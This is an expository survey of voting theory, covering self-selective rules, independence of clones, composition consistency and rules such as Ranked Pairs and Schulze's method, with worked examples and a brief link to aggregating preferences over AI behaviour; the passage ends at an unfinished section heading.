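# Voting rules that choose themselves, resistance to cloned options, and their use in aggregating preferences over AI behaviour

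## Choosing an option and choosing the rule

A voting rule is a method for turning several people's preferences into one decision. Electorates, committees and juries all use voting rules. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study how these rules behave and when they produce different results, in a field called social choice theory. Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, founded the field. They argued over which option should win when there are more than two, and that argument is still unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

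A group that cannot agree on a voting rule may have to vote on the rule as well. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself in that second vote. A separate problem is that whoever draws up the list of options can pad it with near-copies of an option already on it. A rule resists cloning if such additions leave the outcome the same in substance. Koray and Slinko showed in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* that self-selectivity and resistance to cloning are closely connected.

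### Rankings, profiles and rules

An option is anything the group can choose, such as a candidate, a policy, an answer to a question, or a principle. Each voter ranks all the options from best to worst, without ties, and the list of all the voters' rankings is a profile. A voting rule here is a function that takes any profile, on any finite number of options, and returns one winner. (Most papers write "alternative" or "candidate" for an option and "social choice function" for a voting rule.) Koray and Slinko hold the voters fixed and let the number of options vary, because a society that adopts a rule cannot know in advance what it will use the rule to decide.

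Even with three voters and two options, there are eight possible profiles and so 2⁸ = 256 such functions, each assigning a winner to every profile. Theorists therefore narrow the field by imposing conditions, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) sets out the usual ones. A rule is anonymous if any two voters could exchange ballots without affecting the result. It is neutral if exchanging the names of any two options on every ballot also exchanges them in the result. The outcome under a neutral rule depends only on the pattern of the rankings, so a group can apply the same rule to four candidates, four policies or four voting rules.

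A rule is unanimous if it picks the option that every voter ranks first, whenever there is one. An option is Pareto optimal if there is no other option that every voter ranks above it. Any rule that always picks a Pareto optimal option is also unanimous, because an option that every voter ranks first is the only Pareto optimal one. But a unanimous rule may pick an option that isn't Pareto optimal when voters' first choices differ.

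Even mild conditions can be incompatible. Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the names of the options are exchanged, each voter's ballot becomes the one the other cast before. Anonymity then requires the same winner as before, while neutrality requires the other option to win. No rule that always returns a single winner can satisfy both conditions here, and any tie-break must favour an option or a voter.

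Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only single-winner rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Monotonic means that a winner never loses because a voter has moved it up. Grossi sketches the proof. If a rule once chose the option with fewer supporters, anonymity and neutrality would require it to choose the minority's option at every profile with the same split, and monotonicity rules that out. So for anyone who accepts the three conditions, choosing a rule is a real problem only when there are three or more options.

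### Nineteen voters and four winners

Koray and Slinko give a profile in which 19 voters rank four options, a, b, c and d.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

Plurality, the most widely used rule, counts only first places. Option d has six, c has five, and a and b have four each, so d wins even though the other 13 voters all rank it last.

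Plurality with a runoff starts from the same count. If one option has more than half of the first places, it wins. Otherwise, the top two go to a second round, which a simple majority decides. Here d and c advance. All 13 voters who did not put d first prefer c to d, so c wins by 13 to 6.

The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. With four options, a voter's first choice receives three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Option a wins with 4×3 + 4×2 + 5×2 + 6×1 = 36 points, although only four voters put it first. Option b receives 33 points, c 27 and d 18.

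Condorcet's approach is to compare the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two, and a Condorcet rule is any rule that picks such an option whenever there is one. Option b beats a by 10 to 9, c by 10 to 9 and d by 13 to 6, so every Condorcet rule picks b. (At some profiles there is no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank a b c, b c a and c a b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, and Condorcet rules differ in how they deal with such a cycle.)

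The Borda count and Condorcet rules use the same information, since an option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in its contests with each of the others. Option a receives 9, 14 and 13 votes, a total of 36, while b receives 10, 10 and 13, a total of 33. Under a Condorcet rule, b wins because it beats every other option, even though two of those wins are by a single vote. The Borda count also takes the size of each win into account, so a wins because its large victory over c outweighs its narrow loss to b.

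The four rules therefore give four different winners, even though there are no ties and every ballot is sincere. The conditions introduced so far do not help to choose between them. Each option is some voter's favourite and hence Pareto optimal, and plurality, the runoff and the Borda count all satisfy unanimity, anonymity and, ties aside, neutrality. The disagreement does not depend on an unusual arrangement of ballots either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters in which plurality, Borda and Condorcet again produce three different results.

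The voters have good reason to care which rule the group adopts. The six who rank d first would get their favourite under plurality and their last choice under the runoff. Grossi describes a case in which the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had been found dead. Pliny, who was presiding, wanted to acquit them, while other senators proposed banishment or death. The customary procedure was to vote first on guilt and then on the penalty. Acquittal would have lost the first vote, and banishment would have won the second. Pliny asked instead for a plurality vote, which would have acquitted the freedmen with roughly a third of the votes, although a strong majority preferred banishment to either of the other proposals.

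### Two impossibility theorems

Two theorems limit how good any voting rule can be. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow looked for a method that would collectively rank all the options, not only pick a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, with more than two options, no such method can handle every possible combination of voters' rankings and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that x ranks above y whenever every voter places it there, that no single voter's strict preferences always prevail, and that the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

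The other theorem is about honest voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, proved that if a voting rule leaves nothing to chance and at least three options can win under it, then either one voter is a dictator, whose first choice among the options that can win always wins, or at some profile some voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The 19 voters give an example under the Borda count, though here it takes two of them to change the result. Option a wins by 36 points to b's 33. If two of the six voters who rank d b a c submit b d c a instead, b rises to 35 and a falls to 34, so b wins, which both voters prefer to a.

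Arrow's last requirement, about pairs of options, is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the literature on self-selectivity, the same name refers to a different condition, called independence of losing options here. It requires that removing losing options does not change the winner. The Borda count fails both conditions, and the two failures show how they differ.

Removing c, a loser, from all 19 ballots and recounting with two, one and zero points gives b 23 points, a 22 and d 12. The winner changes from a to b although no voter's preferences have changed, which violates independence of losing options. The count also violates Arrow's condition, which concerns changes to the ballots while the list of options stays fixed. With all four options restored, if the four voters who rank a c b d swap c and b, then b rises from 33 points to 37 and overtakes a, which still has 36, even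 though no voter has changed their preference between a and b.

A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the group computes the Borda ranking once, from the full ballots, and keeps it. If c then drops out, a stays on top, because removing a lower option from a fixed ranking doesn't change its leader. But the method that produced the ranking still violates Arrow's condition. Arrow did not clearly distinguish the two ideas. He motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is natural to imagine everybody's preferences staying the same in such a case, with only the set of available candidates changing. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, while Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the opposite view in 1991.

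Independence of losing options is a strong condition. No rule that settles contests between two options by majority satisfies it at every profile, as the earlier example of three voters with the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b shows. Whichever option the rule picks, one of the two losers beats it by two votes to one, so removing the other loser changes the winner. Plurality, the runoff, the Borda count and all Condorcet rules reduce to majority voting when only two options are left, so they all violate the condition.

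### A rule's own test, and copies of an option

If the 19 voters care only about results, their rankings of the options determine their rankings of the rules. A voter who ranks the options a c b d will put the Borda count first, the runoff second, a Condorcet rule third and plurality last. The group can then apply any of the four rules to the voters' rankings of the rules. Koray and Slinko regard a rule that fails to choose itself in this vote as inconsistent. They also grant that people may judge rules on other grounds, and may object to a dictatorship even if they would gain from it. The argument is therefore strongest when voters see a rule as a means to an outcome and know one another's preferences well enough to predict what each rule would choose.

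Adding a copy of an option can change the winner. Suppose an option d′ that hardly differs from d is added to the 19-voter profile, and three of d's six supporters prefer d′. Under plurality, d and d′ then have three first places each, and c wins with five. Under the Borda count, a copy can have the opposite effect. If every voter ranks a copy b′ directly below b, the count with five options gives b 52 points and a only 45, so b wins instead of a. In both cases, no voter has changed their opinion of the original four options. Whoever controls the list of options can therefore make an option lose under plurality, or win under the Borda count, by duplicating it.

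Both questions arise in AI development, where companies and researchers ask people to compare a language model's answers or to choose principles for its behaviour. Copies of an option are easy to make in this setting, since a model can reword an answer any number of times and a principle is just as easy to rephrase. Someone, usually the developer, also has to choose the rule for combining people's views. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, points out that people comparing answers may disagree about which is better, and that the choice of rule is itself a value judgment.

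## 1987 to 1989: clones defined, and the first rules that withstand them

A copy of an option is rarely identical to it, so any test of resistance to cloning depends on what counts as a copy. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed a definition that uses only the ballots. He had encountered the problem at age twelve, when he ran against a girl named Michelle for class treasurer. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

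Tideman defines a clone set as a group of two or more options, but not all those on the ballot, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two of its members. Voters may disagree about the order of the members. If Michelle's supporters all rank Charlotte second and Charlotte's all rank Michelle second, the two girls form a clone set, because Tideman's 13 supporters rank both of them below him.

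This definition does not refer to similarity between candidates. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, connect the two by picturing candidates as points in a space of attributes. If all voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody will rank a third between them. The converse does not hold, because quite different candidates may be ranked next to each other on every ballot by chance. Zavist and Tideman claim only that such ballots are consistent with the candidates being very close together.

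Their axiom, independence of clones, has two parts. Take any profile with a clone set and remove one of its members.

- Some member of the clone set wins after the removal if and only if some member won before it.
- An option outside the clone set wins after the removal if and only if it won before.

If a rule always returns one winner, the condition on outside options implies the condition on the clone set. Both papers also allow rules that can declare ties, and for these the first condition can hold without the second. The axiom does not specify which clone should win, a question that a later and stronger condition, composition consistency, addresses.

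Zavist and Tideman present the axiom as a weak form of a more general requirement that choices stay consistent when the list of options changes. Independence of losing options is one such condition, and all four rules in the 19-voter example violate it. Independence of clones applies only when the option added or removed has a clone on the ballot, and some practical rules satisfy it.

### Splitting and teaming

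Clones can hurt each other. In the following profile, 12 voters rank four options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a1 | a2 | b | c |
| 2 | a2 | a1 | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a2 | a1 |
| 3 | c | a2 | a1 | b |

Options a1 and a2 are next to each other on every ballot, so they form a clone set. Under plurality, b wins with four first places, against three each for a1 and c and two for a2. If a2 withdraws, its two supporters switch to a1, their next choice, and a1 wins with five first places to b's four. The clones had split their vote, and plurality violates both parts of the axiom.

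Clones can also help each other, which social choice theorists call teaming. Suppose three voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a. The Borda count gives a three points and b two. Then a clone, b2, is added, and everyone ranks it just below b. The three voters now rank a > b > b2 and the two rank b > b2 > a, so a has 6 points, b has 7 and b2 has 2. b wins, although a majority still prefers a. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives a larger example, in which adding one clone overturns a majority of 62 to 38 and b beats a by 138 points to 124.

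Under the Borda count, adding copies of an option can overturn any majority short of unanimity. Suppose m voters prefer a to b, n voters prefer b to a, and every ballot ranks k copies of b directly below b. Then a scores m(k + 1) and b scores mk + n(k + 1), so b wins when n(k + 1) exceeds m. A single voter out of a hundred could therefore prevail if 99 copies were added.

### Why single transferable vote passes

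Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One was single transferable vote, which he calls the alternative vote when it fills a single position. Each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining option. If no option has more than half of the ballots, the option with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots moves to the next remaining option ranked on it. This repeats until an option has a majority.

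With the 12 voters, a2 drops out first and its two ballots go to a1, which then has five votes to four for b and three for c. Next c drops out. Its three ballots rank a2 next, but a2 is already out, so they go to a1, which wins eight to four. Without a2 on the ballot, the count starts at five, four and three, and a1 again wins eight to four after c drops out.

The same argument works in general. When a clone is eliminated while another member of its set remains, each of its ballots passes to another clone, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. No outsider therefore gains from the elimination. When only one clone is left, it holds exactly the ballots it would have held had it been the only clone from the start.

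The outsiders also drop out in the same order as before. An outsider that drops out while several clones remain has fewer ballots than each of them, and so fewer than all of them together. The clone set drops out only if its one remaining member, which then holds all the set's ballots, has the fewest. Extra clones can add rounds to the count, but they can't change whether a clone wins or, if none does, which outsider wins.

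If several options tie for the win and a lottery gives each equal odds, every extra clone among them raises the chance that one of the clones wins. Tideman's remedy is to draw a voter at random and elect whichever of the tied options that voter ranks highest.

Single transferable vote has other defects. Suppose four voters rank x y z, three rank z y x and two rank y x z. Option y beats x by 5 to 4 and z by 6 to 3, but it has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated and x wins. The rule therefore does not always pick a Condorcet winner. It also isn't monotonic, so an option can lose because a voter ranked it higher. The other rule that passed, which Tideman calls GOCHA, avoids both defects but declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top.

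### Ranked Pairs

Tideman rejected one way of making any voting rule clone-proof, which was to search the ballots for clone sets, hold a contest within each, and keep only the winner of each set before applying the rule. He called this incoherent because a small change in the ballots can create or dissolve a clone set, and the group would then switch abruptly from one procedure to another.

He proposed a new rule instead, Ranked Pairs, which builds a collective ranking from majority contests. It works as follows:

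1. For every pair of options, find the margin, meaning the number of voters who prefer the majority's choice minus the number who prefer the other.
2. List the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it contradicts the ranking that the results already accepted imply. Skip any that does.
4. Elect the option at the top of the finished ranking.

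One of Tideman's examples shows why the order matters. It has 27 voters and five options, three of which (v, w and x) form a clone set.

| Result | Margin |
|---|---|
| w beats x | 11 |
| v beats w | 9 |
| x beats v | 7 |
| y beats z | 5 |
| v, w and x each beat y | 3 |
| z beats v, w and x | 1 |

Minimax, an older rule, elects the option whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. The clones v, w and x beat one another heavily, so their worst defeats are by 7, 9 and 11 votes respectively. Minimax therefore elects y, which loses to no option by more than 3. If v withdraws, w's worst defeat is its one-vote loss to z, and w wins.

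Ranked Pairs accepts w over x and v over w. Together these place v above x, so the rule skips x's win over v. It then accepts y over z, followed by the wins of all three clones over y. The ranking is v w x y z, and z's one-vote wins, considered last, don't change it. The cycle among the clones affects only their own order. If v withdraws, the same steps produce w x y z.

Ranked Pairs also picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and it is monotonic. But Tideman could prove that it is independent of clones only for profiles with no tied contests and no equal margins, except the equal margins that clones have against each option outside their set. He conjectured that the result held for all profiles and invited others to find a proof or a counterexample.

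Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, two of whom, b and b′, are clones. Ten of the pairwise contests share the largest margin, three votes. The 1987 rule produced a tie among all the candidates who won under at least one order of taking equal margins. Candidate a wins under some orders when b′ is on the ballot but under none when b′ is removed. The orders that elect a can treat the clones differently, for instance by taking b's win over d early and the equal win of b′ over d late.

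Zavist and Tideman's remedy is to order equal margins by a single voter's ranking. Within each pair, the option that this voter ranks higher comes first. The pairs then follow the voter's ranking of their first members and, where those are the same, of their second members. Since the voter ranks no outsider between two clones, no outsider falls between them in the finished ranking either, and they prove that this makes the rule independent of clones at every profile. However, the rule is not anonymous if the tie-breaking voter is always the same person, and chance can affect the result if the voter is drawn at random.

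### Schulze's method and Split Cycle

Two later rules achieve the same property by comparing chains of majority wins. In Markus Schulze's method, a chain from a to b is a sequence of options, starting with a and ending with b, in which each option beats the next. The chain's strength is the smallest margin in it. Option a defeats b if the strongest chain from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain from b to a, and an undefeated option wins. Clones have identical margins against every outsider, so a chain between two outsiders that passes through several clones can pass through just one of them without losing strength. Extra clones therefore leave all comparisons between outsiders unchanged, and every clone has the same chain strengths to and from each outsider. In Tideman's example with 27 voters, v has a chain of strength 3 to y, while the only chain from y to v, through z, has strength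 1. Option v also defeats w, x and z, so it wins.

Split Cycle, a rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, finds the win with the smallest margin in every majority cycle, or all such wins if several are equal, and then discards them all together. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated option wins. This means x's win over y survives only if its margin exceeds the strength of every chain from y back to x, so the argument about chains applies here too. Defeats cannot form a cycle, so if no outsider defeats the clones, at least one clone is undefeated, however many there are. In the same example, x's win over v and z's wins over the clones are discarded, which leaves v as the only undefeated option. At other profiles several options may be undefeated, and the group then needs a tie-break.

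### How easily a campaign can use clones

A rule that violates the axiom may still be hard to exploit. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) studies a campaign manager who can replace any candidate with a block of clones and wants a favourite, or one of the favourite's clones, to win or tie for the win. The manager can't control how voters order the clones within a block, so a plan is certain to succeed only if it works for every possible order.

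| Rule | Losing candidates whom clones can help to win, for some order of the clones | Can success be certain? | Finding the cheapest plan that works for some order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Any with a first place | Never | Easy |
| Plurality with runoff | Any with two first places, and some with one | Never | Easy |
| Veto | Any | Always | Easy |
| Minimax | Any that is Pareto optimal | Never | Easy |
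| Borda | Any that is Pareto optimal | Sometimes | Easy if all clones cost the same, hard if costs vary |

Veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places. A manager who creates more clones of the favourite than there are voters who rank the favourite last guarantees that at least one clone has no last places. A problem is "easy" if the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the election, and "hard" if it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Under k-approval, each voter's top k candidates count as approved. For any k of two or more, it is NP-hard even to decide whether clones can help.

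In one example with a runoff, eight of 17 voters rank c first, while the other nine rank c last and give three first places to each of three rivals. Candidate c reaches the second round and loses it by nine votes to eight. But if two clones of c split the eight first places equally, both clones reach the second round and one of them must win.

Under the Borda count, the manager may do better by cloning another candidate. Suppose three voters rank a c b d and one ranks d c b a. Candidate a wins with nine points to c's eight. If three clones replace b, c wins with 16 points to a's 15, however the voters order the clones. Each extra clone adds four points to c's score, because all four voters rank c above b, but only three to a's, because one voter ranks a below b.

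The table can exaggerate the danger, because it counts a plan that works for only one order of the clones. Under plurality, the manager can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired by adding enough clones, even if voters order them at random. But under minimax, the manager's plan works only if each clone of a strong rival loses to another clone on all but one of the ballots. Elkind and colleagues drew random orders of 20 clones for five voters a million times, and this happened once. With seven voters it never happened. Tideman had already judged the failures of minimax extremely improbable, and suggested that most electorates might reasonably accept them in return for a simpler rule than Ranked Pairs.

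### Plurality and clones that everyone ranks lower

Clones split the vote under plurality only when voters disagree about which clone is better. If they all agree, the inferior clone receives no first places and the winners don't change. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, uses this property to characterise plurality. The paper's condition, 1-Clone Invariance, requires the set of winners to stay the same when a clone of x is added, meaning a new option x′ that every voter ranks immediately below x. Tideman's broader definition covers this case and also cases like a1 and a2 above, where voters disagree about the order.

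Goto proves that plurality is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality and consistency. Rules here may return tied winners. Consistency means that if two separate electorates have some winners in common, the combined electorate elects exactly those. Peyton Young showed in 1975 that any rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality and consistency awards points by rank, possibly with further rounds of points to break ties.

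The clone condition then determines how many points each place earns. If one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, the two options tie. Adding a clone a′ immediately below a on both ballots gives the rankings a a′ b and b a a′. If first, second and third places are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, a has s₁ + s₂ and b has s₁ + s₃. They must still tie, so s₂ = s₃. The clone has s₂ + s₃ points and must not win, so s₁ is larger than s₂ and only first places matter, as under plurality. With more options, the same conclusion follows from a profile in which each option occupies every rank equally often. The Borda count fails the condition because it gives second place more points than third, which is also why b2 could help b in the five-voter example.

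The result depends on the voters' agreement. Goto also considers the case where voters with the same ranking disagree about the clones, with a fixed fraction of each such group placing them below the original and the rest placing them above it. If that fraction is strictly between 0 and 1 and there can be four or more options, the only rule awarding points by rank that always keeps the same winners among the original options is the trivial one that declares every option a winner.

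A master's thesis at Bilkent University in Ankara had already linked plurality to clones. Semih Koray, Slinko's co-author on self-selectivity, supervised it. Öztürk's *Cloning-proof social choice correspondences* (2011) characterises plurality and the Condorcet rule by two conditions, which require that the rule be unaffected when options are replicated (cloning-proofness) or withdrawn (hereditariness). A clone here is a replica of an existing option. Plurality can be cloning-proof only if this notion is narrower than Tideman's clone set, because a2 in the 12-voter profile is a clone by his definition and changes the winner.

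### Do exact clones matter?

The main objection to independence of clones is that real elections rarely contain a clone set. Even in a large electorate, two similar candidates stop being clones if one voter ranks another candidate between them, and the axiom no longer applies to them. For example, if one of the four voters who rank b c a2 a1 switches to b a2 c a1, a1 and a2 are no longer clones. Yet plurality still elects b when a2 is on the ballot and a1 when a2 is not. The objection therefore does little to defend plurality, which still fails when the clones are inexact. It is stronger against a rule that satisfies the axiom, since that rule may still fail with near-clones.

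Elkind and colleagues consider a practical version of the objection, that a campaign may find it very hard to recruit a candidate similar enough to an existing one. They reply with two settings where clones are plausible. A party may nominate several candidates for one position, and voters who pay little attention to politics may see them as much the same. Software agents may vote on a joint plan, and an agent can easily propose minor variations of a plan already on the list. They think it reasonable in both settings to assume that every clone costs the same, and on that assumption even the Borda count is easy to exploit.

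## From 1996: which of the clones should win

Independence of clones does not determine which member of a clone set should win. In the 12-voter profile, single transferable vote elects a1 although nine of the 12 prefer a2. That may not matter to a party that only wants to win the seat, but it goes against a clear preference among the voters.

### Voting among the groups, then within the winner

Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, introduced a stronger condition, composition consistency. It compares a rule's ordinary result with the result of a vote in stages:

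1. Divide the options into clone sets, counting an option that stands alone as a set of one.
2. Treat each set as a single option and apply the rule to the voters' rankings of the sets. Every voter has such a ranking, because nobody ranks an outsider between two clones.
3. Apply the same rule to the members of the winning set, ignoring all other options. If several sets tie, do this within each of them.

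A neutral rule is composition-consistent if this procedure gives the same result as the ordinary vote, however the options are divided into clone sets.

In the 12-voter profile, let A stand for a1 and a2 together. Five voters rank A b c, four rank b c A and three rank c A b. Single transferable vote elects A, just as it elects a1 when a2 is off the ballot. Within A, a2 beats a1 nine to three, so the staged vote elects a2. The ordinary count elects a1, because a2 is eliminated before it can receive votes from the seven voters who rank b or c first. The rule is therefore not composition-consistent.

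One might question whether those seven voters should have a say. Among the five voters who put A first, a1 leads three to two, so a primary restricted to the party's supporters would have nominated a1. Composition consistency instead lets the whole electorate, including voters who would rather see the party lose, choose among the clones.

Laffond and his co-authors seem not to have known Tideman's work, although their definition of a group of similar options in a profile is equivalent to his clone set. Most of their paper is about tournaments, which record only which of any two options beats the other. The test for similarity is looser there, since options pass if every outsider either beats them all or loses to them all. If three voters rank a c d, c a d and a d c, then a and c both beat d and so pass, but they are not clones because the third voter ranks d between them. Later papers mostly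 studied the tournament version of the condition, and many called it only similar or related to independence of clones. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, set out how the two conditions relate for ordinary voting rules and checked which rules known to be independent of clones also meet the stronger condition.

### Why composition consistency implies independence of clones

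Suppose one member of a clone set K is removed from a profile. If K, or what remains of it, counts as one block and every other option as its own block, the voters rank the blocks the same way before and after the removal. A neutral rule ignores the blocks' names, so it chooses the same blocks both times. Under a composition-consistent rule, the winners on the full ballot come from exactly those blocks. Some member of K therefore wins after the removal if and only if one won before, and the same holds for each option outside K, as independence of clones requires. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), had already noted this implication for rules that return lotteries.

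The converse is false, as single transferable vote shows. Berker and colleagues found that most of the other clone-independent rules they examined fail too.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transferable vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alternative-Smith | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schulze's method | Yes | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No | Yes |
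| GOCHA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncovered set (Gillies's version) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, every way of breaking ties | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked Pairs, each voter breaks ties in turn | Yes | No | Yes |

Alternative-Smith first drops every option outside the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside the group. It then drops the option with the fewest first places, and repeats both steps until one option is left. In the 12-voter profile it elects a1, for the same reason that single transferable vote does.

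Schulze's method and Split Cycle elect a2 in that profile, so their failure needs a different example. Here x1 and x2 are clones.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | x1 | x2 | y | z |
| 5 | z | x2 | x1 | y |
| 2 | y | z | x1 | x2 |
| 2 | y | z | x2 | x1 |

Each clone beats y by a margin of 7, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 3. Clone x1 beats the other clone by eight votes to seven, a margin of 1. In the staged vote, the weakest win in the only cycle is z's win over the clones, so the clones win as a group, and x1 then wins within the group.

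On the full ballot there is also a longer cycle, in which x1 beats x2, x2 beats y, y beats z and z beats x1. Split Cycle discards the weakest win in this cycle, x1's win over x2, which leaves both clones undefeated. Under Schulze's method, chains through y and z connect the clones in both directions with strength 3, which exceeds the direct win, so neither clone defeats the other. Both rules therefore produce a tie between x1 and x2. Ranked Pairs elects x1 because it skips z's wins over the clones, after which no accepted win conflicts with x1's win over x2.

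This failure is milder than that of single transferable vote. It requires a majority cycle, since both rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the result here is a tie rather than a win for the wrong clone. Single transferable vote can fail without a cycle. If three voters rank a1 a2 b, two rank a2 a1 b and four rank b a2 a1, a2 beats each of the others head to head, but it is eliminated first and a1 wins.

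GOCHA and the uncovered set both return several winners in the 12-voter profile, where A beats b, b beats c and c beats A. GOCHA returns all four options. The uncovered set drops an option if some rival beats it and every option that beats the rival also beats it. Here a2 beats a1, and c, the only option that beats a2, also beats a1. The rule therefore drops a1 and returns a2, b and c, as the staged vote does. The uncovered set yields a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't help in the hard cases.

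### Three ways to break ties in Ranked Pairs

The version of Ranked Pairs that passes is the 1989 one, which uses a fixed voter's ranking to order equal margins. Berker and colleagues prove this by extending the original proof that the rule is independent of clones. Whenever the rule's finished ranking places x above y, a chain of majority results leads down the ranking from x to y, and the rule processed each of those results before y's result against x. Only one ranking has this property for a given order of results. The finished ranking also keeps clones together. Berker and colleagues show that the property still holds when each clone set is reduced to a single entry, and when all options outside one set are deleted. The rule must therefore produce these shortened rankings at the two stages of the staged vote, so the winner is the same as when all options are voted on at once.

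To make this version anonymous, Holliday and Pacuit, following a suggestion by Tideman, proposed letting every voter act as tie-breaker in turn and declaring all the resulting winners tied. The rule is then no longer composition-consistent. If one voter ranks a b c and another ranks c b a, then a wins with the first voter as tie-breaker and c wins with the second, so the rule returns a and c. But a staged vote that treats a and b as a clone set returns all three options, because the set ties with c, and a ties with b within it. Option b wins only when the first voter breaks the tie between the set and c and the second voter breaks the tie within the set.

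### A tree of clone sets and a general repair

A profile can contain many clone sets, some inside others and some overlapping. Suppose one voter ranks a b c d and another d c a b. Then {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c} are all clone sets, and the last two overlap. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko showed in 2012 that a single data structure, called a PQ-tree, can represent all of a profile's clone sets. Each option is a leaf of the tree, and the tree has two kinds of branching point.

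- At a P-node, no group of branches short of all of them forms a clone set.
- At a Q-node, every voter ranks the branches in one fixed order or in its exact reverse, so any run of neighbouring branches forms a clone set.

In the example, the top of the tree is a Q-node with the branches {a, b}, c and d. The branch {a, b} is a P-node that splits into a and b.

Berker and colleagues use the tree to turn any neutral rule into a composition-consistent one:

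1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. At a P-node, apply the original rule to the branches, as if each were a single option, and follow the winner.
3. At a Q-node, apply the rule to the first two branches only. Follow the first branch of all if the first wins, the last branch of all if the second wins, and every branch if they tie.
4. Continue until only single options remain. These are the winners.

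Comparing the first two branches is enough at a Q-node because every pair of branches divides the voters in the same way. If the first beats the second, it beats all the others too, and if the second beats the first, each branch beats all those before it. For the 12-voter profile, single transferable vote repaired in this way chooses A at the top of the tree and then a2.

The repair makes no difference when a profile has no clone sets, or when the original rule is already composition-consistent. It preserves anonymity, the election of a Condorcet winner, and the guarantee of a single winner. It stays fast if the original rule is fast. With n voters and m options, building the tree takes on the order of nm³ steps, and the rest takes at most m·g(n, δ), where g(n, k) is the time the original rule needs for n voters and k options. Here δ is the largest number of branches at any P-node, or 2 if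 there are none. A rule that is impractical for a hundred options may therefore be practical if the hundred fall into small nested groups. Brandt, Brill and Seedig had established a similar result for tournaments in *On the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Composition-Consistent Tournament Solutions*.

But the repair does not preserve monotonicity. Suppose two voters rank e f g h, four rank g e f h, two rank f g e h and three rank h e f g. Options e, f and g form a clone set, which beats h by eight first places to three. Within the set, e has five first places to g's four, so repaired plurality elects e. If one of the last three voters moves e to the top, giving e h f g, no clone set is left and the repaired rule becomes ordinary plurality. Then g wins with four first places to e's three. Option e has lost because a voter ranked it higher, which cannot happen under ordinary plurality.

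Tideman had rejected methods that search the ballots for clone sets because they can cause this kind of abrupt switch. Berker and colleagues respond by weakening the requirement. Their clone-aware monotonicity covers only changes that leave every clone set intact, and the repair preserves it. They weaken two other conditions in the same way. One is that an extra voter never does worse by voting, and the other is that options outside the group that beats all others do not affect the result. The adjustment is reasonable if clone sets reflect a real and lasting similarity between options. It is less convincing if clone sets can arise by chance, as Zavist and Tideman acknowledged they can.

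Laffond and his co-authors had offered a different repair, the smallest composition-consistent rule that includes all the original winners. This can add winners and so turn a clear result into a tie.

### No anonymous rule for whole rankings

Some tasks require a full ranking, such as combining the results of several search engines. A ranking rule is composition-consistent if it keeps each clone set together, orders the sets as it would if each were a single option, and orders the members of each set as it would if they were alone on the ballot. Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule can satisfy this condition, even if the rule may return several rankings when there are ties.

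Two voters with the rankings a b c and c b a are enough to show the conflict. When two voters disagree about two options, an anonymous and neutral rule must return both orders. If a and b are treated as a clone set, the rule must therefore return a b c, b a c, c a b and c b a. If b and c are treated as the clone set, it must return a b c, a c b, b c a and c b a. The lists differ, so no rule can satisfy both. The conflict doesn't arise when the rule returns only winners, since all three options win either way.

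The theorem does not cover the fixed-voter version of Ranked Pairs, because that version is not anonymous. Berker and colleagues also note that the impossibility does not hold if the number of voters is always odd, because two options can then never tie in a direct vote.

### Candidates who decide whether to run

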